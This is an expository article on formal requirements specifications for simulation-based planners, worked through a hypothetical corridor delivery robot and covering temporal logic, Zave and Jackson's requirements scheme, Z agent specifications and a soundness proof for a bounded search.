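# Formal requirements specifications for autonomous systems that plan by simulation

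## How an autonomous system plans by simulation

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to achieve goals, without step-by-step human direction. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars and software agents that carry out errands on the web. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) excludes thermostats because they follow a fixed rule (heating on below one temperature, off above another) and their readings need no interpretation.

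Many autonomous systems plan, which means that they work out a course of action before they take it. A system that plans by simulation uses a model of its surroundings, the simulator, to predict what would follow from each candidate action. It compares the predicted outcomes and takes the action that scores best. Testing a bad action in simulation takes some computing time, whereas trying it in the real world could break a robot. But the system's grounds for expecting a plan to work come from its own simulator and scoring rule, and either may be wrong. A formal requirements specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must achieve and under what assumptions, is meant to supply a standard from outside the planner. What the specification must cover depends on how the planner chooses an action.

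### The planning loop

*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a small mobile robot whose software includes a simulator of the robot and its surroundings. The robot is a good first example because every step of the loop is visible.

The robot begins by observing. A tracker picks out the objects and other robots nearby. Observations are partial, since a camera cannot see round a corner, so a planner in general has to estimate the state: the facts about the world that bear on what happens next, such as positions, speeds and battery charge. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey still in preprint, keep these things apart in their notation. The environment has a hidden state $x_t$ at time $t$, the system receives an observation $o_t$, and it maintains a belief $b_t$ about the hidden state, which it updates after each action $a_t$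 and each new observation:

$$b_{t+1} = \mathrm{Bel}(b_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The planner never has $x_t$ to work from. It has the estimate.

Next the system proposes candidate actions and predicts their results. Winfield's robot generates its possible next moves and simulates each in turn. Each simulated run is called a rollout. According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, which covers the same architecture, the robot typically tests 30 candidates, looks 10 seconds ahead for each, and repeats the cycle every half second. That comes to 300 simulated seconds every half second, so the simulator has to run about 600 times faster than real time. This probably partly explains why simulators inside planners are often crude. For example, Winfield's robot assumes that every other robot will keep its present speed and direction unless an obstacle gets in its way.

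The system then scores each simulated outcome. The scoring rule reflects the designer's preferences, and small choices in it matter a good deal. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) discusses a robot of this type in a space with a hole that people may walk into. Its engine simulates all available actions and gives each outcome one number for the robot and one for the human, with 0 for an actor who stays safe. The robot normally avoids collisions with people, but if the simulation predicts that someone will fall into the hole, the scoring rule may lead the robot to collide with that person.

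Put compactly, the planner solves a problem of this form:

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} C\big(f(\hat{s}, a_{1:H})\big)$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the estimated state, $a_{1:H}$ a candidate sequence of $H$ actions, $f$ the simulator, and $C$ the cost that the planner assigns to the predicted outcome. Some planners maximise a reward instead, which is equivalent with the sign reversed. The choice cannot depend on anything missing from $\hat{s}$ and $f$, or on any consideration that $C$ leaves out.

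Finally, the system acts, then plans again from what it observes. Winfield tested this loop in a corridor, where the robot had to get past five moving robots that stood in for people and had only simple obstacle avoidance. Compared with a robot that only reacted, it travelled slightly further, but the likelihood of another robot coming within its safety radius fell to zero. In a follow-up, two robots with the same engine approached each other head on. Four of the five runs went smoothly. In the other, each robot wrongly predicted that the other would hold its course, so both turned toward each other at once and dodged back and forth, as people do on pavements, before getting past. Replanning gave them the chance to recover from their first prediction.

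### Four kinds of planner

Forward search is the oldest and simplest way to plan by simulation. The planner simulates every available action from the current state, then every action from each resulting state, and so on until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. Sifakis describes the environment as a graph of states, in which the system triggers some transitions and the environment triggers others. A plan must reach a state called Target and avoid a state called Bad, whichever transitions the environment makes. If the graph is finite, an algorithm can compute every such plan. But with four possible moves at each step, there are already more than a million sequences of ten moves, so practical systems search only a limited number of steps ahead, recompute as they go, and use heuristics to skip unpromising branches.

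Monte Carlo tree search copes with the same explosion by examining some moves more than others. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes its four phases. Selection follows the tree of moves examined so far to a part worth examining further. Expansion may add a new position there. Simulation, or play-out, estimates how good that position is, and backpropagation carries the estimate back up the path to update every earlier move on it. The cycle repeats until the computing budget runs out. Many game-playing programs work this way. The resulting estimates come from a sample of futures, concentrated on the moves that looked good early on.

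Robots that move arms or wheels choose among continuous quantities, and engineers commonly use model-predictive control for them. The planner optimises a sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, carries out only the first part, observes again and repeats. *LaLa-World* (2026) gives the example of moving a cup from a hand to a table without hitting the objects around it. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts where each would leave the cup, and keeps the sequences with the lowest cost. It then fits a distribution to those sequences and draws new samples from it, which is called the cross-entropy method. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) uses the same method for robotic manipulation, with a geometric cost that depends on the task, and replans repeatedly from the latest observation.

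Both of these robot systems also plan with a learned world model, a simulator that a neural network has learned from data, so the fourth kind of planner overlaps with the others. Forward search, tree search and model-predictive control differ in how they generate and compare candidate plans. A learned world model supplies the predictions, and a designer can use one with any of the three. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) changed the planning method separately from the model. It used existing world models but replaced the procedure that improves candidate plans, and it matched or beat the strongest existing planners in three test domains with 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest competitor.

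A learned simulator often works on a latent state, a list of numbers that the network computes from a camera image. The planner in *LaLa-World* minimises the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of a picture of the goal. Nobody has to write down what "the cup is on the table" means, but closeness between latent states is only a proxy for closeness in the world. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) point out that a planner which optimises a single learned score can favour action sequences whose predicted end state, once decoded into ordinary quantities, does not match the goal. Their planner also requires the decoded quantities to agree with the goal, and it searches differently. Across four control tasks, it raised average success from 77.5% to 94.8% with the same world model. Since several things changed at once,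 it is unclear how much of the gain came from the better score.

Language-model agents apply the method to software. They act by calling tools, for example to query a database, open a web page or run a command. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys what it terms text world models, which take the current situation and a candidate action and predict the resulting web page, terminal output or reply in text. An agent can use these predictions to compare several calls before making any of them. The simulator in *Seer* (2026) predicts the responses to individual tool calls for this purpose, and *Lookahead-R* (2026) predicts whether a call will succeed, how long it will take and how useful it will be.

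These predictions need not be accurate in every respect. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model may not know what a stock-price service will return. The system uses the model to predict only the format and structure of the answer, which is enough to anticipate what further calls the agent would make and keep it within a budget. The system simulates a single sequence of future calls. Tree search would be infeasible because the agent writes the arguments of each call freely, so the number of possible actions is unbounded.

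Whether planning in simulation helps depends on the measure. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) compared agents that planned their tool calls in simulation with an ordinary agent that made one real call at a time and reacted to the reply. On 24 tasks that spanned several tool servers, 77.7% of the ordinary agent's calls succeeded, compared with 100% for every simulating agent. But when another language model scored task fulfilment out of 100, the ordinary agent got 46.8 and the simulating agents got between 31.4 and 38.5. The simulating agents did not revise their plans during execution in these runs, for reasons of cost, so the comparison is partly between an incomplete planning loop and an agent that kept observing. Ganapavarapu and Patel think the result shows that the evaluation gives too little credit for avoiding failed and unnecessary calls, and they propose an additional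 measure that rewards this. A person who asks for a task to be done would presumably still care most about fulfilment.

Even with an accurate simulator, a system may choose badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models choose at each step between acting in the real task environment and trying the action in a simulator. For the interactive tasks, the simulator was a clone of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most of the models did worse on average when they had access to the simulator, though the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some hardly ever used it, and others misread what it showed. The tests stop at GPT-5, and newer models may well do better.

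### The planner's simulator and the test simulator

Engineers use the word "simulation" both for a way robots can plan and for a way to test them, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *On the use of simulation in robotics* (Choi, Crump and colleagues, 2020) lists both among the opportunities for the field. A robot carrying a stack of plates could use a simulator inside its planner to predict the consequences of its next move while it works, and so learn to take the top plate and leave the middle one alone. Engineers can also place the entire robot, including its planner, in a test simulator before anyone builds or releases it. There they can repeat rare or dangerous situations without risk to people or hardware.

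Test simulators tend to be more detailed and slower than planning simulators. *Behavior of a Person-Following Robot in Pedestrian Environments* built a virtual 100-metre indoor corridor, filled it with simulated pedestrians at various densities, and ran each scenario 30 times with different random seeds. Test simulators are still models, and they differ from reality in their own ways. *Integrated decision-control for social robot autonomous navigation considering nonlinear dynamics model* rebuilt a real street scene in the robot simulator Webots, but turned parked vehicles into solid boundaries and deliberately made one corner harder to pass than the real one.

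The same software can serve as the planner's simulator or as a test simulator. Li and colleagues note that text world models are used both to guide agents and to evaluate them, and Qian and colleagues offered their agents, as a planning aid, a copy of the environment in which the agents were scored. The two roles differ in who relies on the output. The system uses the planner's simulator to choose its next action, whereas engineers use the test simulator to learn about the system as a whole, including any faults in the planner's simulator. The test simulator can reveal those faults only if it does not share them. If neither simulator includes pedestrians, for example, testing will not reveal that the planner fails to account for them.

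### The corridor robot

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot starts with 8 units of battery charge, and each move uses 1 unit. It can reach its destination by two routes. The direct corridor takes 5 moves and passes through a shared cell, a stretch of floor where people may stand. The bypass takes 7 moves and avoids that cell.

The people who run the building require the robot to deliver within 8 moves, never enter the shared cell while someone occupies it, and finish with at least 1 unit of charge. Both routes meet the deadline. The corridor leaves 3 units in the battery and the bypass leaves 1, the minimum allowed.

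Suppose the planner's score counts only the number of moves, with fewer being better, and its simulator contains walls, cells and a battery but no people. The planner simulates both routes, and both reach the destination, the corridor in 5 moves and the other route in 7. It selects the corridor, the robot drives to the destination, and the system reports success.

The calculation is correct, since five is less than seven and the robot did arrive. The delivery met every requirement if the shared cell was empty when the robot crossed it, but if somebody was standing there, the robot broke the requirement that people in the building would probably care about most. The report is the same in either case. Replanning after every move would not have helped, because the simulator has no people in it and the planner therefore cannot represent a person in front of the camera. The bypass was available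 throughout and would have satisfied all the requirements whether or not anyone was in the corridor, but it scored worse. The system's report of success is correct by its own simulator and score, which leaves open what standard anyone else should use to judge it.

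## What a formal requirements specification states

The people who run the building need to judge the corridor robot's delivery without relying on the robot's own simulator or score. A formal requirements specification lets them do this, and it is precise enough to determine whether a given run conforms.

### States, actions and observations

For the corridor robot, let a state consist of its position $p$, its charge $q$, and a variable $h$ that equals 1 when someone is in the shared cell and 0 otherwise. Suppose the map has a starting cell, four cells along the corridor, six along the bypass and a destination, which makes 12 positions. With 9 levels of charge (0 to 8) and 2 values of $h$, the set of states $X$ has 216 members. The set of actions $A$ contains the moves between neighbouring cells. The set of observations $O$ contains everything the robot's sensors can report.

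Three functions connect these sets:

$$T : X \times A \to \mathcal{P}(X) \qquad \mathrm{Obs} : X \to O \qquad \pi : O^{+} \to A$$

The transition function $T$ takes a state and an action and gives the set of states that may come next. It gives a set because the robot does not control everything, such as whether someone is in the shared cell after a move. In a probabilistic specification, $T$ assigns a probability to each possible next state. The observation function $\mathrm{Obs}$ gives what the sensors report in each state. The planning function $\pi$ takes the observations so far and gives the next action. One way to compute $\pi$ is to simulate the candidates and pick the one with the lowest cost.

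These functions take a starting state and generate traces, which are sequences of states and actions. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues explain in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) that formal methods usually identify a property with the set of traces that have it. A system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce is in that set, so one good run is not enough to show that it does.

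The observation function limits what any planner can achieve. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot detect who pressed a button or who left, so its software receives the same observations whether or not the right person got out. The software has to act the same way in both cases, so the customer needs a different lift to meet the requirement.

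### Goals and temporal operators

The simplest goal is a set of states that the system must reach. For the robot, these are the states where it is at the destination with at least 1 unit of charge. A second set can contain the states it must avoid on the way, such as those where it and a person are both in the shared cell. Engineers sometimes call this combination a reach-avoid requirement.

Requirements about order or repetition need a language that describes whole traces. Temporal logic provides one by adding operators to ordinary logic. The formula $\Box\varphi$, read "always $\varphi$", is true of a trace if $\varphi$ holds in every state from now on. The formula $\Diamond\varphi$, read "eventually $\varphi$", is true if $\varphi$ holds now or in at least one later state. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to visit five areas near the windows of a building, in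 any order:

$$\Diamond B \wedge \Diamond C \wedge \Diamond D \wedge \Diamond E \wedge \Diamond F$$

A formula can nest the operators, and their order matters. If $P$ means the robot is at its charger, $\Box\Diamond P$ requires the robot to keep coming back, while $\Diamond\Box P$ requires it to go there at some point and never leave. Another common pattern, $\Box(P \to \Diamond Q)$, requires every $P$ to lead to a $Q$, for example every order to a delivery.

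A subscript on the operator can set a time limit, so $\Diamond_{[0,8]}\varphi$ means "$\varphi$ within 8 steps". Without a limit, a robot that has not yet delivered a parcel has not broken a requirement to deliver it eventually, however much time has passed. If the requirement is to deliver it within 8 steps, the robot has either met or broken it by the end of the eighth.

Some goals set a probability instead, such as requiring the robot to avoid entering an occupied cell in at least 99% of runs. Aviation standards are often probabilistic, measuring fatalities per 100,000 flight hours. If someone is in the shared cell on 2% of the robot's arrivals there, the corridor route meets a 95% threshold but fails a 99% one. A single collision doesn't show whether the robot meets such a goal, so engineers need many runs or a probabilistic model of the people to check it.

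### Requirements and objectives

A requirement divides runs into those that conform and those that do not. An objective, the score a planner maximises or the cost it minimises, ranks plans. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, makes a related distinction for software designs: one can check whether a design satisfies its requirements by looking at that design alone, but must compare it with others to call it optimal. Likewise, the trace of a single run shows whether a robot arrived, but not whether it took the shortest route. The best available plan can therefore break a requirement, and a plan that meets every requirement may score poorly.

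Designers often try to express a requirement as a penalty in the score. Suppose the corridor robot minimizes the number of moves, plus 1 if it enters the shared cell while someone is there. With a person in the way, the corridor scores 6 and the bypass scores 7, so the planner still takes the corridor. It switches to the bypass only if the penalty exceeds 2, and a longer bypass would require a larger penalty. A requirement to keep out of an occupied cell forbids entering it no matter how many moves that would save.

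Engineering documents sometimes state both a requirement and an aspiration in one sentence. Sogokon and colleagues quote a spacecraft specification that requires the pointing error to be below 1 degree "as a threshold" and 0.08 degrees "as an objective". They point out that the thresholds are critical to safety while the objectives are only desirable, and discuss a proposal to rank requirements by importance, with safety first and comfort last. A planner that followed such a ranking would not accept a collision in exchange for a smoother ride.

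### Domain assumptions, specification and requirement

Software can only read sensors and send commands, whereas the people who pay for it care about parcels and pedestrians. In their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a scheme that connects the two. The requirement $R$ is a condition that should hold in the world. The domain assumptions $K$ describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The specification $S$ describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world. (This is a narrower use of "specification": a formal requirements specification contains all three.) They must fit together so that

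$$K, S \vdash R$$

which means that $R$ follows logically from $K$ and $S$, with no further facts about the world.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The computer that controls the turnstile cannot detect an entry, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. A visitor cannot enter without first pushing the barrier, and cannot push it while it is locked. The computer can therefore prevent unpaid entries by locking the barrier at the right times. Jackson and Zave limit the claim about locking to cases where unlock and lock signals alternate, because they do not know what the mechanism does otherwise.

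They also restrict what $S$ may contain, so that a programmer can implement it without knowing anything about zoos. $S$ may mention only events that the machine shares with its surroundings, may constrain only those that the machine controls, and may use only conditions that depend on the past. "Unlock the barrier if the visitor is going to pay" is not allowed because it depends on the future.

Jureta quotes the conditions under which Zave and Jackson consider the work finished. The customer has confirmed $R$, and somebody has checked that $K$ is true of the environment. $S$ obeys the restrictions. One proof derives $R$ from $K$ and $S$, and another shows that $K$ and $S$ are consistent. Consistency matters because anything follows from a contradiction, so a specification that required the computer both to lock and not to lock the barrier at the same moment would "meet" every requirement.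 The checks on $R$ and $K$ are informal, and no proof can replace them.

Jackson's lift example shows how much depends on $K$. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises a further 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that stops the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear made the car rise 12 inches instead, the same software would leave it 3.75 inches too high while still satisfying $S$. $K$ must also include assumptions about the equipment. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) gives a train-door example in which the requirement holds only if the assumptions about the sensor and the actuator hold too.

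A planner's simulator is itself a version of $K$, with assumptions about how far a move takes the robot, how much charge it uses and what people do. The engineers have therefore written down and checked one account of how the world behaves, while the planner runs another. Where the two differ, the planner relies on assumptions that nobody has confirmed. If the simulator is learned, there may be no written account to compare it with. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Failure to Alignment* that the behaviour of a machine-learning system depends implicitly on assumptions about its training data and operating environment. They argue that developers have to make these assumptions explicit before they can reason about whether the system meets its requirements.

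### The corridor robot's specification in full

Call the corridor cells $c_1$ to $c_4$, with $c_3$ as the shared cell, and the bypass cells $d_1$ to $d_6$. The domain assumptions are:

- $K_1$: The robot begins at the start with 8 units of charge, and the run ends when it reaches the destination.
- $K_2$: Each time step is one move. A command to move to a neighbouring cell takes the robot there and uses exactly 1 unit of charge. The robot cannot wait.
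- $K_3$: At every step, someone may enter or leave the shared cell, whatever the robot does.
- $K_4$: The robot reads its position and charge correctly. From the start and the corridor, its camera also reports correctly whether anyone is in the shared cell. From the bypass, it cannot see the cell.

$K_4$ defines the observation function. $K_2$ and $K_3$ define the transition function for a move from $p$ to a neighbouring cell $p'$ with at least 1 unit of charge left:

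$$T\big((p,q,h),\,p'\big)=\{(p',\,q-1,\,0),\ (p',\,q-1,\,1)\}$$

The requirement is:

$$R:\quad \Diamond_{[0,8]}\,(p=\mathrm{dest}\wedge q\ge 1)\ \wedge\ \Box\,\neg(p=c_3\wedge h=1)$$

In words, the robot must reach the destination within 8 moves with at least 1 unit of charge, and it must never be in the shared cell together with a person. The building's rule that the robot must never enter the cell while someone occupies it does not specify whether the cell has to be empty when the robot sets off towards it or when it arrives. The formula requires the cell to be empty when the robot arrives. The formula also makes it easier to notice that the 8-move deadline never has any effect, because a robot that starts with 8 units and must finish with 1 can make at most 7 moves.

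The simplest $S$ is to take the bypass every time by commanding $d_1$ to $d_6$ in order and then the destination. By $K_1$ and $K_2$, the robot arrives after 7 moves with $8-7=1$ unit of charge. It never enters $c_3$, so the safety rule holds whatever people do, and the proof does not use the camera.

A more ambitious $S'$ would have the robot take the corridor if the camera shows an empty shared cell at the start, and the bypass otherwise. $R$ does not follow from $K$ and $S'$, because $K_3$ allows someone to step into the cell while the robot is travelling. Turning back would not help, because even from $c_1$ the full trip would take $1+1+7=9$ moves and the battery allows 8. The robot therefore has to choose its route with its first move.

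To justify $S'$, the engineers would have to replace $K_3$ with the stronger assumption that a shared cell that is empty when the robot sets off stays empty for the next three moves. This might be true at night but false at lunchtime, and it might stop being true once the robot is in service. Jackson warns that a new system can change people's habits in ways that are hard to predict, and that $K$ has to describe the world as it will be with the system running.

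### Three faults behind one bad plan

Suppose someone stands in the shared cell throughout, and the robot takes the corridor anyway. The real trace breaks the safety rule on the third move, in the state $(c_3, 5, 1)$. To find out why, an engineer can check $R$ against the rollout that led the planner to choose this route.

If $R$ cannot be evaluated on the rollout, the fault is in the state set. The formula uses $h$, but the planner's states contain only position and charge. The real states $(c_3,5,0)$ and $(c_3,5,1)$ both become $(c_3,5)$, so any scoring rule gives a safe crossing and an unsafe one the same score. The designer could forbid $c_3$ and send the robot round the bypass every time, but that is stricter than the building's rule. To express the actual rule, the planner's states must include $h$.

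If the rollout satisfies $R$, the fault is in the transition function. Here the planner represents the person and assigns a prohibitive penalty to an unsafe crossing, but its simulator predicts that the person will walk away in time. The rollout reaches $(c_3,5,0)$ and the real robot reaches $(c_3,5,1)$. Comparing the two traces state by state shows that position and charge agree throughout and only $h$ differs. Raising the penalty would not help, because the rollout does not incur it.

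If the rollout itself breaks $R$, the fault is in the objective. The simulator correctly predicts that the person will still be there, but the score counts only moves, so a 5-move plan scores better than a 7-move plan.

A planner can have more than one of these faults. The robot in the original example had no people in its simulator, and its score counted only moves. If its designers had added $h$ to the states but left the score alone, the robot would have predicted the collision accurately and still chosen the same plan.

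Bennaceur and colleagues look at failures more broadly than the account above, which assumes that the failure lies inside the planner. In their framework, engineers simulate many scenarios and look for traces that violate $R$. Each violation is evidence that the domain assumptions are incomplete, that the requirement is vague or unrealistic, or that the machine's specification does not achieve it. They tried the method on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with children, with pedestrians who crossed from left to right, and with bad weather.

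They count a violation as a valid failure only if the scenario lies within the conditions in which the system should work. They learned from extreme fog, for example, that they had not set the limits of those conditions properly. Similarly, if a visitor picked up the corridor robot and put it down next to someone in the shared cell, $K_2$ would be false of that run, and the run would reveal little about the planner. The distinction is necessary, but a developer could use it to excuse any embarrassing result by declaring the scenario out of scope afterwards, which is a good reason to write down $K$ before the tests.

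### Specifying agents in Z

Researchers were writing mathematical specifications of agents long before learned simulators became common. Some used Z, a notation based on set theory and first-order logic. A Z specification consists largely of schemas, each of which declares variables and states conditions on them. For example, a schema might declare two natural numbers, *first* and *second*, and require that *first* never exceed *second*. Other schemas describe operations by relating the values of variables before the operation to their values after it.

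Luck and d'Inverno, in *Formal Methods and Agent-Based Systems*, use Z to build a general account of agents from a few basic concepts. An attribute is any feature of the world, such as the fact that a tree is green. An environment is a non-empty set of attributes, an action adds or removes attributes, and a goal is a non-empty set of attributes that describes a desirable state of affairs. They leave open how a particular program would represent any of these. Functions specify what an agent can perceive, what it does perceive, which actions it performs and how those actions change the environment. These functions closely resemble $\mathrm{Obs}$, $\pi$ and $T$.

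Luck and d'Inverno separate the agent's view of the environment from the environment itself, although both are sets of attributes. The function that selects actions takes both as inputs. They explain that the action an agent performs may differ from the one it intended, because its perceptions may be incomplete or wrong. A specification that included only the agent's view could not express such a mistake.

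d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues (1998), in *A Formal Specification of dMARS*, apply Z to a working system. dMARS was then the latest version of the Procedural Reasoning System, an agent architecture with applications that included fault diagnosis on the space shuttle and air traffic management. Several other programs claimed to follow the same architecture but differed from it in important respects, and nobody had defined it precisely enough to settle which were right. The Z specification was to serve as a benchmark. It defines beliefs, goals, plans and intentions as mathematical types, and describes the cycle in which an agent observes events, selects a plan and carries out the next step.

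dMARS agents do not plan by simulation. They choose from a library of plans that programmers wrote in advance. The specification is still instructive, because of what conformity to it would establish. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it is an $S$. An engineer could use it to check whether a new program works as a dMARS agent should. But it allows an agent's beliefs to be incomplete or incorrect, so a program could conform in every detail, act on a false belief and let its users down. To rule that out, one would need a $K$ and an $R$ as well.

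### Goals that arrive at run time

A delivery robot gets its destinations from customers, after its designers have finished their work. *Requirement Specification, Analysis and Verification for Autonomous Systems* (2021) acknowledges that designers of autonomous systems cannot fully know the goals or environments in advance, but maintains that applications that need assurance still need requirements. One solution is to specify the form a goal may take and what the system must do with any goal of that form.

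dMARS handles goals in this way. A goal is either to achieve a condition or to find out whether one holds, and the arrival of a new goal is one of four kinds of event that can trigger a plan. Luck and d'Inverno also let agents adopt goals from other agents or generate their own. An agent that generates goals picks them from a stock of known goals, according to how well they serve its motivations. The designers can therefore specify the range of possible goals without knowing which the agent will pursue.

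*The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) calls for more flexibility than this. In its example, a factory system is assembling one product when someone tells it to make another instead, with some new tools and a list of defects to avoid, and it should respond at once. Users would state goals and constraints in a language that refers to the system's states and can include relations its designers never anticipated. The paper describes this design but reports no trials of it. Such a language would make it harder to predict what the system might have to do.

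For the corridor robot, the designers could replace the fixed destination with any room $g$ in a set $G$. If the robot recharges before each order, the delivery requirement becomes:

$$\forall g\in G:\ \Box\big(\mathrm{order}(g)\to\Diamond_{[0,8]}(p=g\wedge q\ge 1)\big)$$

The safety rule stays the same for every order. If $G$ contains a room 9 moves away, no robot with this battery could meet the requirement. The designers could allow the robot to refuse orders, but then a robot that refused every order would conform. They would have to add that the robot may refuse only when no plan would work under the domain assumptions.

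### The argument for a formal specification

With these pieces in place, the case for specifying a planner formally has six premises:

1. The planner judges plans by its simulator and its objective.
2. Either of these can be wrong without anything in the planner revealing it.
3. To decide whether the system meets its requirements, people therefore need a standard that is independent of the planner.
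4. That standard has to be precise enough to decide the cases that come up.
5. People can write such a standard correctly.
6. The standard is worth what it costs.

If all six are true of a system, its developers should write a formal requirements specification for it.

Premise 1 describes how these planners work. Premise 2 is true of the corridor robot, except that a robot that compares its predictions with its observations can sometimes detect an error in its simulator. At $c_2$, it might observe that the person is still there, contrary to its prediction. By then it has used 2 moves, and going back to take the bypass would bring the total to 11. A missing variable or an incomplete score is worse, because neither produces a mismatch for the robot to detect.

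Premise 3 follows fairly directly, but keeping the requirements independent of the simulator takes some effort. An engineer who drew them up from the simulator's list of variables would leave out people, as the simulator does. Jackson's point that requirements can be stated without reference to the machine suggests that writing them that way is a partial safeguard. However, the standard need not be written. Sogokon and colleagues note that a driving examiner interprets the rules of the road and watches for violations. The examiner is independent of the driver and doesn't use formulas.

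The case for formality therefore depends on premise 4. An examiner can judge one drive but cannot watch a hundred thousand simulated runs, and two examiners may disagree. Traffic law requires drivers to take "reasonable care", and German rules on overtaking forbid them to endanger anyone behind. Before a program can check either rule, someone has to decide what it means in terms of distances and speeds. Precision is probably most valuable when machines do the checking or when people are likely to dispute the result. Engineers don't all have to write symbols to be precise. NASA's tool FRET lets them write requirements in a restricted form of English with a precise meaning, which they can then turn into temporal logic.

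Premise 5 is the most doubtful. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) repeats a dialogue from Zave and Jackson in which Able proposes a formula that allows only students to enrol in courses. Baker doubts that only students enrol, and Able answers that this is what "student" means. The formula is precise, but it doesn't tell them who is a student. The corridor robot's $h$ has the same weakness. Someone must decide whether it equals 1 when a person leans into the shared cell from the next one, or when the only occupant is a guide dog. Jackson advises building on a small number of basic terms that people can recognise reliably.

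Scale is also a problem. The British Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and one team that wanted to check an unmanned aircraft against them formalised just three passages. Probably no one will write a complete and correct specification of good conduct in the air, or even in a corridor, but the argument doesn't need one. The robot's $R$ contains nothing about noise or courtesy, and the bad plan still violates it. Specifications contain mistakes too, but the claim that people can write some important requirements correctly is much easier to defend than premise 5 as it stands, and it is enough to support formalising those requirements. Premise 6 is disputed and depends on how serious a failure would be.

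Engineers who test the robot instead of writing a formal specification still need a partial one, because they have to decide what counts as a pass. Suppose they put the robot through a thousand deliveries in a test simulator and release it if it passes. If a run passes whenever the robot arrives in time, the bad plan passes. A check that fails any run in which the robot and a person are in the same cell is the safety half of $R$, perhaps written as a single line of code. The engineers' choice of test scenarios also assumes something about where people stand and how they move, which belongs in $K$.

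The objection is stronger against the idea that every team needs a full model and a proof, since a few well-chosen pass conditions may bring most of the benefit. But those conditions miss behaviour that no test covered. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to find every failure, because their search covers only the kinds of scenario that someone has described to it. Their simplified experiments had no pets or running pedestrians, for instance, although their software can include both. A general formula also applies to runs that nobody thought to test. A monitor, which is a program that checks traces against a formula, could later evaluate $R$ on a real delivery if the robot's log records whether anyone was in the shared cell.

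## When a planner is correct inside its own simulator

Engineers can check whether the planner's conclusions follow from the simulation before they check whether the simulator is accurate. Showing that they follow would not show that the corridor robot is safe, but it would rule out one source of bad plans. It is also much easier to prove than anything that involves the real building.

### Four properties of a planner

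Let a model $M$ consist of a starting state $s_0$, the actions available in each state, a function $f$ that gives the next state, a set $\mathrm{Goal}$ of states to reach and a set $\mathrm{Bad}$ of states to avoid. A plan $\pi$ is a finite sequence of actions. It solves $M$ if simulating it from $s_0$ ends in $\mathrm{Goal}$ without passing through $\mathrm{Bad}$, and $\mathrm{Sol}(M)$ is the set of plans that do this. A planner $P$ takes $M$ and returns either a plan or the answer "no plan". An engineer may want to prove four conditions, each for every model that the planner might receive:

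- Soundness: if $P(M)=\pi$, then $\pi\in\mathrm{Sol}(M)$.
- Completeness: if $\mathrm{Sol}(M)\neq\emptyset$, then $P(M)$ is a plan.
- Optimality: if $P(M)=\pi$, then $\pi\in\mathrm{Sol}(M)$, and $C(\pi)\le C(\pi')$ for every $\pi'\in\mathrm{Sol}(M)$, where $C$ is the cost.
- Termination: $P$ returns an answer after finitely many steps.

Most of these properties are of little use alone. A planner that always answers "no plan" is sound and terminates, and one that returns the same plan for every problem is complete, because completeness only requires it to return something. A planner that is both sound and complete finds a correct plan whenever one exists, but it may run forever when none does. If it also terminates, people can rely on the answer "no plan".

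All four conditions refer to $M$, not to the building. If $M$ has no people in it, the 5-move corridor plan belongs to $\mathrm{Sol}(M)$, and a sound and optimal planner will return it even when somebody is standing in the shared cell. The claim that a planner is sound therefore means little unless the model is specified.

### A proof for a short search

The following search looks for a plan of at most $D$ moves. It keeps a list of pairs $(s,\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the plan that led to state $s$.

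1. Put the starting state $s_0$ and the empty plan on the list.
2. If the list is empty, answer "no plan".
3. Take the first pair $(s,\pi)$ off the list. If $s$ is in $\mathrm{Goal}$, return $\pi$.
4. If $\pi$ has fewer than $D$ moves, simulate each action $a$ available in $s$. Whenever the result $s'=f(s,a)$ is not in $\mathrm{Bad}$, add $s'$ and the plan "$\pi$, then $a$" to the end of the list. Go back to step 2.

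The soundness proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass through the loop and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is:

> For every pair $(s,\pi)$ on the list, simulating $\pi$ from $s_0$ reaches $s$ in at most $D$ moves without passing through a bad state.

At the start, the list contains only $s_0$ with the empty plan, so the invariant is true as long as $s_0$ is not bad. Taking a pair off the list cannot make the invariant false. When step 4 adds a pair, $\pi$ leads safely to $s$ by the invariant. One more action leads to $s'$, which step 4 has checked against $\mathrm{Bad}$, and the longer plan has at most $D$ moves because $\pi$ had fewer than $D$. The invariant therefore holds after every pass. When step 3 returns $\pi$, the plan leads safely to $s$, and $s$ is in $\mathrm{Goal}$, so $\pi\in\mathrm{Sol}(M)$.

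If each state has finitely many actions, there are finitely many plans of up to $D$ moves. The planner adds each plan to the list at most once and removes one on every pass, so it eventually terminates.

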